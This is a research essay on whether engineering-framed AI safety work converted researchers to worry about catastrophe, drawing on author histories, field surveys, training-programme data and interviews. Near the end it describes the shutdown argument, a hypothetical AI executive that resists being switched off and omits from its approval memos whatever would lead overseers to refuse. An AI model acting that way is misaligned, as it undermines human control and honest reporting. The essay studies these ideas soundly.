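If the framing built a field with other concerns, researchers who entered through practical problems should be no more worried after several years than similar researchers who never entered. The share of worried people in the field should fall as it grows, even if their number rises. For example, if 80 of the original 100 safety researchers are worried, and 900 newcomers arrive of whom 10% are worried, the number of worried researchers rises from 80 to 170, but their share falls from 80% to 17%. A survey that reported only the share would suggest that researchers had stopped worrying, even though none had changed their minds.

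How researchers entered the field should also predict their views better than what they study. Among interpretability researchers, those who came through the forums or donor-funded training should be much more worried about catastrophe than those who came from ordinary doctoral programmes.

If gentle introductions divert people from catastrophic risk, researchers who receive one should end up working on it less often than similar researchers who hear the blunt argument. If talk of extinction keeps people out of the field, invitations that don't mention it should attract more researchers, and more of them should stay. Both could be true, and advocates would then have to choose between a larger field and one more focused on catastrophe.

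## The view that concern came first, tested on the authors of Concrete Problems

On the third account, most of the safety researchers best known for worrying about catastrophe were worried before they encountered any engineering framing of the problem. They took up robustness or interpretability to address a danger they already believed in. People do not always publish their beliefs in the order they form them, so these researchers can look like converts because several published on practical faults before they became famous for warnings.

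Effective altruism was one obvious source of such people. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of a critical book about OpenAI, reports that many members of the company's safety group were early adherents of the movement. Online forums encouraged their readers to work at the major AI laboratories, especially those that seemed to need more people watching over safety, so a laboratory that hired from these forums got staff who were already worried. Money probably mattered too. Funding for safety research with ties to the movement passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. According to the chapter, some newcomers came for the money and others for the ideology.

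According to the same chapter, people who liked effective altruism's general premise soon absorbed a wider set of beliefs. Someone who joined to fight malaria and came to fear rogue AI did change their mind, but because of an ethical movement, not a paper on engineering problems. Such cases are consistent with the third account, which rules out only that practical safety work made these people worried.

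### How departures can look like persuasion

Attrition alone could make a safety group more worried over the years, so a rise in concern is not necessarily a problem for the third account. Suppose 200 researchers enter a safety field and 20 of them are concerned about catastrophe. Over the next few years, 120 of the unconcerned researchers leave, perhaps for better-paid jobs, and all 20 of the concerned stay. Nobody changes their mind, but the concerned share rises from 10% to 25%, since 20 of the remaining 80 researchers are concerned.

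Conversion could produce the same figure. If all 200 had stayed and 30 of the unconcerned had become concerned, the share would also be 25% (50 out of 200). Both processes can also happen together. If the same 120 people leave and 10 of the 60 unconcerned researchers who stay become concerned, the share is 37.5% (30 out of 80). Departures alone would have raised it to 25%, so attrition accounts for 15 points of the rise and conversion for the other 12.5.

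Surveying the same people repeatedly would distinguish attrition from conversion. A second survey of the original 200 would still find 20 concerned researchers if the change were all attrition, and 50 if it were all conversion. The survey would need to include those who have left, because some people may leave the field when they become worried, for instance to work on policy. Where nobody ran a survey, records of departures can help. If the 120 who left had shown no interest in catastrophe, attrition is a likely explanation for the higher share among those who stayed.

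For a single career, the best evidence is a dated statement from before the person entered the field. Later recollections are less reliable, since people tend to describe their past in ways that suit their present views or their audience. The lack of an early statement is weak evidence either way, because in 2016 many machine learning researchers thought worries about superintelligence were silly, and a researcher who shared those worries had a reason to keep quiet.

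### Six authors

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is a useful test because Amodei and his five co-authors all endorsed the engineering framing at the same time. The paper lists three of the six as working at Google Brain, then Google's main laboratory for deep learning.

| Author | In June 2016 | Later career | Evidence of earlier concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | OpenAI; co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic | Clear interest, uncertain degree of worry |
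| Jacob Steinhardt | Doctoral student, Stanford | A year at Open Philanthropy and OpenAI; professor at UC Berkeley | Clear |
| Paul Christiano | Doctoral student, UC Berkeley | OpenAI; founder of the Alignment Research Center, which he again heads in 2026; OpenAI Foundation board | Clear |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | OpenAI; co-founder of Anthropic | Lacking |
| John Schulman | OpenAI, as a co-founder | Anthropic in 2024; chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab from 2025 | Indirect |
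| Dan Mané | Google Brain | Unclear | Lacking |

### Amodei before he worked in AI

In the conversation Conn recorded in August 2016, Amodei explained how he became interested in safety. Speech recognisers trained on clear, unaccented American speech performed terribly on accents and background noise. Google's photo service labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Then he took up reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, and saw companies begin to use it to control physical equipment. He said this was roughly where his interest started.

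He described a second influence in the same conversation. He had known for a while about the work of Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI research fellow and one of the first people to warn about superintelligent AI. He found it thought-provoking but believed that researchers should, for now, stick to the kinds of systems people were already building.

Amodei took part in a discussion of MIRI's strategy before he moved into AI, though this interview alone might suggest that he was an engineer who came to worry about catastrophe after noticing that systems were brittle. He met Yudkowsky, Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, on 27 October 2013. The summary that MIRI (2014) published describes him as a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics and a member of the effective altruism community. In August 2016 he said he had been in AI for a couple of years, which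 puts his move into the field after the meeting.

In the 62-page transcript that MIRI (2014) released with the summary, Karnofsky opened the meeting by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often talked about how bad MIRI's strategy was. People rarely put that much effort into discussing the strategy of an organisation whose purpose they think absurd. Amodei's interest in catastrophic risk therefore came before his work on speech recognition, whatever he later emphasised to a machine learning audience.

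It is harder to say how worried Amodei was. Yudkowsky described an AI that makes people happy by making them smile and then, once it is powerful enough, fills the universe with smiley faces. Amodei and Steinhardt found this kind of failure implausible. Amodei pointed out that the AI would need a detailed model of people to make them smile, and he found it strange that its programmers would give such a system so brittle a goal. He also suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs would first misunderstand the world in some other way and so never become a threat. Yudkowsky argued that failed predictions expose a system's false beliefs, but that nothing similar corrects a wrong goal.

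By 2016 Amodei was writing about reward hacking, of which the smiley-face machine is an extreme example, and in 2017 he was using the boat-racing program to warn about powerful systems. The transcript is consistent with two readings of this. Practical experience may have made him take this class of failure more seriously, which would be a limited conversion in someone who already cared about the subject. Or he may never have doubted that designers could choose the wrong objective, and objected only to Yudkowsky's version, which relied on a sudden jump to superintelligence.

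His view was still moderate a year after the paper. He told Wiblin in July 2017 that there was perhaps a better than even chance that it would become clear how to make artificial general intelligence safe as people got closer to building it. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is worth doing even though the smoke sometimes comes from a barbecue.

Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI and announced Anthropic in 2021. According to *Gods and Demons*, they had disagreed fundamentally with OpenAI's leaders about how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, described Amodei's recent predictions about the threat from AI as head-turning, though the pledge in the title responds to inequality rather than to that threat. If Amodei did become more alarmed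 after 2017, the progress of AI explains it at least as well as his own paper does. Many people in his circle thought the danger more urgent after the leap from OpenAI's GPT-2 language model to GPT-3.

### Steinhardt and the origin of the framing

Steinhardt's research looks even more like the path in the first account. According to the notes to a podcast, Imbue's *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*, he moved from reasoning with limited computing power to robustness, and then, through a year at Open Philanthropy and OpenAI, to measuring what AI systems can do. *Jacob Noah Steinhardt*, a profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, gives his reasons for caring about "AI existential safety". He expects AI to transform society in the coming decades, and perhaps to surpass almost all human labour. From these two pages alone, a reader could conclude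 that he was a robustness researcher who gradually came to worry about catastrophe.

The earlier documents suggest the opposite. At the 2013 meeting, Steinhardt was already debating how to give a superhuman system the right goals. He accepted that this was a real problem but thought people would have strong incentives to solve it before such systems existed. He doubted Yudkowsky's view that designers had to build safety in from the very beginning, and thought more technical work on safety would let them add it later.

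Three months later, in a conversation that MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase, Steinhardt told Muehlhauser he thought MIRI's main difficulty in engaging other researchers might be cultural distance. To motivate the problem of AI safety, he would point to bad outcomes from poorly engineered systems. He would add that people were relying more and more on autonomous systems, so somebody had to work out how to avoid unacceptable software errors. Muehlhauser replied that he had written a draft along those lines some time before, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but that some people weren't excited about the framing.

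More than two years before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, a future co-author was recommending the engineering framing as a way to reach other people. That framing cannot have been what first interested him in AI safety.

He also wrote about the risk under his own name before the paper, in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, an essay from about 2015, when he was a doctoral student. He hoped it would encourage other AI researchers to set out their own views. The essay covers systems that could outperform humans in all or nearly all domains, has separate sections on "ordinary" and "extraordinary" engineering, and then discusses near-term research in pursuit of long-term goals. This last part is close to the plan of the 2016 paper.

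Amodei had also thought about recruitment. At the 2013 meeting, he and Karnofsky said it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety issues, while Yudkowsky said it was hard. Amodei told him not to wait until he had a precise mathematical problem to hand over, because academics were clever enough to do the rest if MIRI explained in ordinary English what the problem was and why people should care. Yudkowsky expected to have to solve most of a problem himself before anyone else would take it up. Steinhardt conceded that Yudkowsky's approach would attract more researchers, since they could get a paper by doing only the trivial part that remained.

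"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" resembles Amodei's proposal in that it uses plain language and suggests experiments instead of theorems. The similarity shows that he and Steinhardt had been discussing for years how to bring academics into safety work, though it doesn't prove that they wrote the paper to convert anyone. Karnofsky had said at the same meeting that the best path was to convince people in Steinhardt's field that the danger was real.

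Steinhardt has since suggested a different way for technical work to change minds. In the podcast he compared AI with climate change, where heat waves and fires eventually made the problem obvious, but later than one would want. Subtler measurements gave people a reason to act sooner, and he thought they also made people more ready to be convinced by the extreme weather when it came. He is interested in measuring AI systems partly for the same reason. On this theory, a researcher might become worried after seeing a trend in the data, even without having worked on a safety problem.

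### Christiano's route from theory to engineering

Christiano was already doing mathematics with MIRI in 2013. Muehlhauser told the October meeting that Christiano was developing a theory from a November 2012 workshop, had just given a talk on it at Harvard, and was turning it into a journal article. The theory deals with systems that reason about the truth of their own statements. Yudkowsky said that some famous obstacles to this may disappear once a system can assign probabilities to its statements and doesn't require infinite precision. MIRI was interested because it expected advanced AI to modify itself, and wanted to know how such a system could reason reliably about its own changes.

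That mathematics isn't conclusive evidence, because someone could enjoy it without worrying about anything. Christiano's writing from 2015 is better evidence. He argued that methods for aligning AI must scale with its intelligence, or a large gap will open between what people can do safely with machine learning and what they can do efficiently. Taylor (2016) cites this argument in a research agenda for systems much more capable than today's. Christiano published this concern about future systems before Concrete Problems appeared.

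Christiano's later engineering seems to have grown out of the theory. At the 2013 meeting, Steinhardt mentioned a question he had heard from Christiano about how a machine with unlimited computing power could acquire its goal if it did not know what the goal was supposed to be. Four years later, Christiano was the first author of the OpenAI and DeepMind paper in which a system learns its goal from a person's choices between video clips. In the first account, a researcher would have started with the clips and come to the question about powerful machines afterwards.

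In a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on existential risk from AI, Christiano estimated that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He thought a complete failure would lose close to 100% of humanity's potential. His estimate therefore implies a 10% to 20% chance of failure if every failure is complete, and a higher chance if partial failures are common. He imagined a world in which machines do almost all the important thinking, as if there were ten bad employees for every human. His default picture was a gradual drift in which people understand less and less of what is going on and their instructions somehow stop having any effect.

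That interview shows how worried he was in 2021, five years after the paper, so it can't establish what he believed before. The 2015 argument can, at least roughly, but neither shows how he first came to worry. Muehlhauser told the 2013 meeting that technical research attracted very strong thinkers more easily than strategy did, and that he was inviting workshop participants to join a reading group on a draft of Bostrom's book. So MIRI was already using technical problems to bring people to the larger argument, though its problems came from mathematical logic. If some participants became worried that way, their cases would support the idea that technical work can lead to concern, but not the claim that present-day engineering does.

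Christiano and Steinhardt also knew each other through teaching. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt*, reports that they and three others founded SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers, in 2012. Its instructors taught the core ideas of effective altruism, and in 2016 and 2017 they gave more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk. Those classes came too late to show when anyone became concerned, but the programme is a sign of how small this circle was, since Schulman also taught a class there.

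### Olah, Schulman and Mané

Schulman's class at SPARC was on optimisation, a standard mathematical subject, so it shows who his colleagues were but is little evidence of what he believed. He had also co-founded OpenAI in 2015. *Gods and Demons* says that the idea of safety as protection against rogue AI was part of the company from the beginning, but a talented researcher could have had many other reasons for starting an AI laboratory. Schulman and Steinhardt later co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which listed new problems for the field under robustness, monitoring, alignment and the reduction of hazards in deployment. Signing a second agenda five years after the first suggests a lasting interest in safety, but it doesn't show when any worry about catastrophe began.

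Olah is one of the uncertain cases. *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, an interview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, covers his unusual start, which included a $100,000 fellowship, and the journal he founded to explain existing results clearly. Neither suggests that he feared AI early on. When Olah announced the 2016 paper, he called most earlier discussion of AI safety very hypothetical and speculative, and said it was essential to ground concerns in real machine learning research. He may have said this because he was a sceptic himself, or because he was worried and wanted to reach sceptics.

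Three years later, Olah had developed views on AGI safety. evhub (2019) summarised them on the AI Alignment Forum in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, and Olah replied that the summary was pretty accurate. In the comments he considered whether interpretability might speed up dangerous progress as well as make AI safer, and he expected the benefits to come first. He also thought that systems which learn by acting posed a much wider range of accident risks than other systems. These comments suggest that he had thought about what powerful AI might do, but he gave no probability of catastrophe in them.

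If Olah was not worried before 2016, he may be an example of the first account. He had practical problems that he cared about, and he worked alongside Amodei, who had been discussing catastrophe since 2013. But he could equally have been worried all along. He credited many of his ideas to a community of interpretability researchers around his journal, but warned that not everyone in it would agree with him about safety and strategy. This is slight evidence against the idea that the work itself changes minds, because some colleagues who had done similar research had reached other conclusions.

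For Mané, the public record offers little beyond the Google Brain affiliation on the paper, so this case supports neither account.

The documents support the third account for Steinhardt and Christiano, and for Amodei too, though his worry may have grown later. They do not justify extending that conclusion to all six. These three cases are clear largely because MIRI recorded its conversations and put them online. Olah and Schulman left fewer records, and someone who left no record in 2013 may have been worried, indifferent or persuadable.

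### The readers of the paper

A defender of the first account can accept these histories and object that the authors are the wrong people to examine. They wrote for machine learning researchers who had not argued with Yudkowsky, so whether the paper worked depends on how it affected those readers.

The objection is good and applies to prominent safety researchers in general. People who worried about catastrophe early had more time to found organisations, write agendas and become famous. A sample of famous names will therefore overrepresent people who were concerned first, even if most worried researchers in the field arrived later and by another route. The third account could be true only of the leaders.

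A convert should have shown some sign of indifference to catastrophic risk before taking up one of the five problems, and should later have credited the paper or the work with changing their mind. Named examples are hard to find. Etzioni continued to dismiss existential risk, Karnofsky was already worried, and Kaufman remained undecided. None of the three went on to spend years on the technical problems, so their cases can't show how such work affects people's views.

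The lack of testimony is only weak evidence that few readers changed their minds. Someone who started working on distributional shift in 2017 and became worried about catastrophe in 2022 might remember a conversation with a colleague, or the first time they used a capable language model, and forget the paper that brought them into the field. Researchers also have little reason to publish accounts of how their beliefs changed. But without such testimony, advocates can't claim that the paper succeeded in persuading people either.

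The researchers who received AI safety grants from the Future of Life Institute in 2015 could offer a better test, because the institute chose them a year before Concrete Problems appeared. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy funded the grants. The recipients came from different fields and included Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University; Manuela Veloso, who headed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon; Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss AI institute IDSIA; and Wendell Wallach, who worked on control and responsible innovation at Yale's centre for bioethics. A grant shows only that the recipient was willing to work on something the institute regarded as safety.

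Steinhardt was a recipient too, and his case shows how little the work produced under a grant can tell us about a researcher's worries. The institute recommended $88,050 for SPARC, so that more of the next generation of AI researchers would be thoughtful and conscious of safety. The technical paper listed under the grant, by Steinhardt and Percy Liang, gives a way to estimate how often a model errs on new, unlabelled data that may look completely different from its training data. The method assumes that the data split into three parts with a certain kind of statistical independence. It doesn't depend on any view about extinction, but Steinhardt had been discussing that subject for at least three years by then.

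The students' later paths varied as well. SPARC took 30 to 35 of them each summer and, according to Kumar, did not push them towards AI or effective altruism. Some alumni interested in AI founded a company that made financial spreadsheets less error-prone. The programme also inspired a European version that focuses explicitly on AI risk. These are anecdotes about a few students who heard about existential risk directly, not through the engineering framing.

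A good follow-up would ask all the 2015 grantees what they believed when they applied, check their answers against the applications, and ask what they believe now. It would also include the applicants the institute rejected. They had shown a similar interest in safety, so a difference between the two groups would be some evidence of the effect of being paid to do the work. No such comparison seems to exist.

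## What people working on AI safety believe and how they entered the field

Surveys are the main evidence of what most people working on AI safety believe, because most of them never co-wrote a famous paper or had a recorded argument with Yudkowsky. The surveys find a lot of concern about catastrophe, but they were sent mostly to people who were likely to be concerned.

### Surveys of people already in the field

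In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in work on existential risk, surveyed attendees on the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Nobody gave a figure below 5%, and nine gave 70% or more.

The survey question did not mention AI, and it combined outcomes that some respondents considered very different. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The sample was also narrow. A critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, given them influential memos to read, and then polled them. An organiser accepted the point about invitations but thought many attendees had probably answered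 before reading the memos.

Although the attendees were worried, only 15% picked technical AI safety when choosing up to three areas that most needed significant extra resources. It ranked tenth of fourteen areas. Advocacy and policy were among the most popular choices.

Two older projects show how much opinion varied within the field even before its recent growth. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024, choosing them for their seniority, varied opinions and backgrounds, and ease of access. Nobody from MIRI was available. McLean acknowledged that everyone approached was at least somewhat persuaded that AI was an existential risk.

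McLean asked interviewees whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and, if so, how. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which an AI with the wrong goals seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight did not necessarily disagree, since not every topic came up in every interview. One interviewee, Nora Belrose, put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% but the chance of AI making extreme inequality permanent at around 5%. A survey only about existential risk would count her as concerned, although she thought takeover, the best-known scenario, was very unlikely. Some interviewees also thought the safety movement had relied too much on theory and had put people off with weird or extreme views. These criticisms were the starting point for the engineering framing.

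McLean compared the project to an earlier survey by Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI. In May 2021 Bensinger contacted about 117 people who researched long-term AI topics at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university institutes, or who had recently left OpenAI. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and how likely it was that this would happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Among the 44 who replied, the median answers were 20% and 30%.

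Bensinger predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organisations would answer more than 10% to a question like the first. Only 11 of 19 respondents (58%) did, and Bensinger thought the field had probably changed in the meantime. That would fit the second account, in which newcomers lower the worried share, but 19 people are too few to show it. On the second question, MIRI staff averaged 80% and OpenAI staff about 21%. MIRI may have hired people who were already alarmed, or its staff may have alarmed one another.

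Another survey of the field at about the same time found a median of only 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, although it counted deliberate misuse as well as accidents. It had 75 respondents, and fewer of them came from MIRI. It also offered a list of answers, fourteen of them below 10%, which may have made low estimates seem more normal. Two surveys in one year differed this much, so the medians from 2021 and 2026 can't establish a trend.

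None of the three projects asked people how they had entered the field or set out to include people who dismiss the danger. By contrast, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts, including safety researchers, to understand why they disagree.

### How people say they entered

In 2023, the funder Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They listed the four most important influences on their careers, with no suggested answers to choose from. Asya, who works on the funder's programme for bringing more people into the field, published the results in 2026.

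| Influence | Share who put it in their top four |
|---|---|
| A university group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| LessWrong | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| Redwood Research, a safety non-profit | 3% |
| MATS | 2% |

The 27 common answers include no technical paper and no commercial AI laboratory. This supports the third account, but only weakly, because of the sample. The funder wanted to learn what its own grants had achieved, and it surveyed people whose work it cared about. An engineer who read "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and now tests self-driving cars would probably not have received the survey. The question was also about careers, and what leads someone to a job may not be what made them worried.

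Transformer reports that many of today's most prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's work, including a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, helped shape their decision to join the field. In the wider group covered by the table, only about one person in nine named his writing.

Asya also collected individual stories. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, was given Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015 and later studied machine learning to prepare for safety work. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, went from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter and then to AI after reading *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk. Another contributor joined an effective altruism group at Oxford and argued about AI safety with friends there before taking it up.

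Some of these people changed their minds through books and friends before they began safety research. The closest case to the first account is a Harvard student who had long thought superintelligence would be frightening but did not expect it in his lifetime. He joined a reading group on AI safety, made close friends there, and grew more convinced that the problem was urgent as language models improved. Friends he respected and progress in AI both seem to have influenced him. None of the stories began with a technical fault in a present system, although Asya chose people whose work seemed especially valuable rather than a cross-section of the field.

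A job at a laboratory tends to come late in these accounts. One contributor discussed existential risk at weekly gatherings in a Harvard dining hall, attended a course on interpretability, and led the student safety group before joining OpenAI. Asya's collection has no account from somebody who took an ordinary engineering job at a laboratory and began to worry there, which would be good evidence for conversion.

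The routes are also hard to separate. *How to become an AI safety researcher* draws on interviews with people in the field. All of them knew at least something about effective altruism or rationality, the movement around LessWrong that tries to improve how people reason, and most were active in one of the two. Most had also done research as undergraduates, often on other subjects, and almost all had pursued a doctorate. Someone with this background could truthfully say they came through a movement or through technical research, depending on how the interviewer asked.

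In one small inquiry, the organiser searched the members of an online safety course for people who had worked in machine learning before they became interested in safety, and asked what had first convinced them. Only three such people replied. They had first heard of the subject through sources such as 80,000 Hours and LessWrong, and all three named *Superintelligence* as a deep influence. Three people on a safety course can't represent machine learning researchers, but an explicit argument about catastrophe seems to have persuaded them, even though they had worked in machine learning first.

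In *How did you find out about AI Safety?*, Ana, a sociology student at the University of Buenos Aires, asks for more accounts of how people first learned about AI safety, what made it compelling, and how they got involved. These are the right questions, but the appeal was posted on LessWrong, so it will mostly reach that site's readers.

### What training programmes select for

MATS, one of the main ways into the field, looks for people who are already concerned about catastrophe. It tells prospective applicants that its only goal is to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and it wants people who are committed to that goal and already know the main models of how AI could cause harm.

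MATS's own data suggest that applicants' views matter in selection. MATS asked its roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 to rank several AI risks, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how well it matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compared these scores with the mentors' later choices. Mentors put 15.1% of the top-scoring fifth of applicants on their lists of preferred candidates, compared with 3.8% of the bottom fifth.

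This is direct evidence of selection, but not necessarily selection for worry. Applicants who know the field well may be better researchers and may also know which ranking MATS favours. Most of the gap arose before mentors saw the applications, because low scorers were less likely to reach the last stage. Having taken part in more types of safety activity, such as courses and research programmes, predicted almost nothing.

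Most MATS alumni who answered a 2024 survey were working on alignment, but this does not show that the programme made any of them care about safety. *MATS alumni impact analysis* (2024), which the programme produced itself, covers the cohorts from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of those alumni (46%) replied. Of the respondents, 78% were working on alignment, including 29% who did so independently, and 1.4% were working on making AI more capable. A more recent notice, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, says that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security. In the 2024 survey, 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, pointed out that people this motivated would probably have found their way into alignment research anyway.

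In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. The most common answers were better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24). A change in how they saw the risk was not among the main answers. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, so former fellows who decided that the danger was exaggerated and went to work elsewhere may well be underrepresented.

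Still, a few comments in the 2024 survey suggest that being part of a community can strengthen commitment, as the first account predicts. One former fellow said they would probably be less committed to a career in safety without the sense of a caring and competent community. But another felt out of place and lost some interest in the field.

### The newcomers

Transformer reports that applications to MATS have risen roughly twentyfold in three years. The programme's own counts for a later period show much slower growth. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 1,184 completed applications for the sixth cohort, 878 for the seventh and 2,210 for the tenth, which began in summer 2026. Both could be right if most of the growth came before the sixth cohort, or if the twentyfold figure includes unfinished applications.

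A place on a selective programme can lead to a well-paid job at a laboratory, so a rise in applications does not necessarily reflect growing worry about catastrophe. Kidd has said that a growing number of mentors care mainly about whether fellows can do research, usually in machine learning, and less about how much they know about safety strategy. He sees this as an improvement.

Some people in the field fear that the newest fellows know little about the danger. One critic said that by the end of a programme, half of them could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd called this incorrect. A researcher who attended in both 2023 and 2025 said that some of the 2025 fellows had no particular concern about existential risk but most were very concerned, and that in an informal poll a significant minority seemed to have pre-ordered Yudkowsky's new book. The same researcher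 recalled having to take an introductory safety course before the 2023 programme but not before the 2025 one.

These are only impressions, but fellows who arrive mainly for the engineering are the people the first account is about. They work on a technical problem beside colleagues who often worry about catastrophe. It would be valuable to know what they believed before and after the twelve weeks they spend there.

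### A survey that would compare the routes

No survey seems to have compared how worried people are by how they entered the field, or to have followed them from the time they entered. Thomas-Walters examined 17 training programmes and found that none had published data on a comparison group or followed up with the applicants it rejected. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run a large introductory course, said the difficulty is that people take a course because they are already interested in its subject.

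Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants who narrowly got into a programme with those who narrowly missed. The two groups should be similar, because selection is imprecise near the cutoff. MATS (2026) found that applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Kidd objected to choosing fellows by lottery, partly because mentors are volunteers who want the strongest candidates, but comparing near misses would not require a lottery. However, each programme is small, so several would have to combine their data.

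Thomas-Walters wanted to measure careers, which researchers can often look up years later. Beliefs are harder to recover, so a survey would have to record them at the start. It would recruit new doctoral students and laboratory employees as well as programme applicants. It would ask them when and where they first came across the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, what drew them to safety work, and how likely they think it is that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control by 2100. Two years later, it would repeat the probability question in the same words.

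Suppose that people who came through a technical problem put the chance of catastrophe at 3% on average when they entered and 8% two years later, while the average among similar machine learning researchers outside safety rose from 3% to 6%. Three points of the five-point rise would match the general trend, and safety work might explain the other two. If people who came through effective altruism went from 20% to 22%, they would still be far more worried than the technical entrants, almost entirely because of what they believed at the start. The survey would have to trace everyone who left the field, because the average could rise when less worried people leave, even if nobody changes their mind.

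The survey would also need to be anonymous and separate from any application, because applicants to MATS have an obvious reason to sound concerned, while people starting in an ordinary university department may have a reason to sound sceptical. MATS already has risk rankings from almost 2,200 people who applied in 2026, most of whom it rejected. If it asked the fellows and the applicants it narrowly rejected to rank the risks again in 2028, it could see whether the fellows had moved closer to its own view of which risks matter most. The rankings would not show how likely the fellows thought any of those risks were.

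## Which arguments move machine learning researchers

In 2022, Vael Gates, who later ran the pilot study of introductory readings, presented the argument for catastrophe to ordinary machine learning researchers, recorded their reactions, and checked months later whether anything had changed. Few others have done this.

Gates interviewed 97 researchers that February and March, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and the other five on recommendation. The interviewees' median age was about 30, and 38 were doctoral students. They were much more like the intended readers of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" than leaders who attend summits on existential risk are. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Eighty-three let Gates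 share anonymised transcripts, which are on a website called *Interviews*.

### Two arguments and the replies to them

Gates asked whether and when humanity would build AI general enough to do the job of a chief executive or a scientist. The conversation then moved to two arguments. The misalignment argument is that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates's example was an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Engineers struggle to turn wishes like these into a formula that a system can optimise, and they may still struggle when AI chief executives exist.

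The shutdown argument is that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off or limiting them. Suppose the AI chief executive notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. It will get closer to its goal if it keeps running, even though it has no built-in wish to survive. If a person has to approve its plans after reading a one-page memo, the AI can leave out whatever would make that person refuse.

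Of the 95 researchers who responded to the misalignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point. For the shutdown argument, it was 55 of 91. Gates's analysis counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it, which is a generous measure. At some point 58 people called the misalignment argument invalid, so at least 18 called it both valid and invalid in one conversation. Some of them may have been persuaded, and others may have granted the point and then thought of an objection.

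Many of those who objected to the misalignment argument expected engineers to solve the problem during normal development, or to catch faults in testing before release. Some said that designers would not choose an objective with dangerous consequences, or that a system did not have to be perfectly aligned. Others pointed out that people are often badly aligned with one another, and thought this limited how much worse AI could be. Those who objected to the shutdown argument usually replied that nobody would design the objective that way, or that people or other AI systems would monitor the system. Seventeen researchers were more concerned about people misusing AI, and 11 thought AI less dangerous than other large-scale risks.

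Most of these objections are predictions about engineering, so practical safety work could weaken or strengthen them, depending on how well a researcher's own fixes turn out.

Researchers' views on whether and when general AI would arrive also mattered. Of the 97, 73 said at some point that humanity would build it, but only 32% of those 73 expected it within 50 years. Thirty said at some point that it would never happen, though nine of them also gave an estimate of when it might. The other 21 maintained that it would never happen, most often because they could not see it coming from current methods. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, a summary of what did and did not predict researchers' reactions, Gates concluded that believing general AI will happen is close to a prerequisite for worrying about it.

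### What lasted for six months

At the end of July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 researchers to request permission to share their transcripts and ask follow-up questions. The other 11 had already agreed to share theirs, so Gates did not ask them the questions. Of the 86, 82 replied. Forty-two (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to take a new action in their work. If the interview had no effect on the 15 who were not asked or did not reply, the shares of all 97 would be 43% and 12%.

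That is a lot for a conversation of under an hour, but the questions allowed only yes or no, and "a lasting effect" could be in either direction. A researcher who came away thinking that the case for catastrophe was weaker than expected could truthfully have answered yes. About 60% of the people who had not called the misalignment argument valid reported a lasting effect, compared with 45% of those who had. The first group may have been persuaded later, or may have found the subject interesting. The answers about new actions are just as hard to interpret, because a yes could mean reading one paper or changing the direction of a laboratory. The person asking the questions had also made the arguments, which may have encouraged polite answers.

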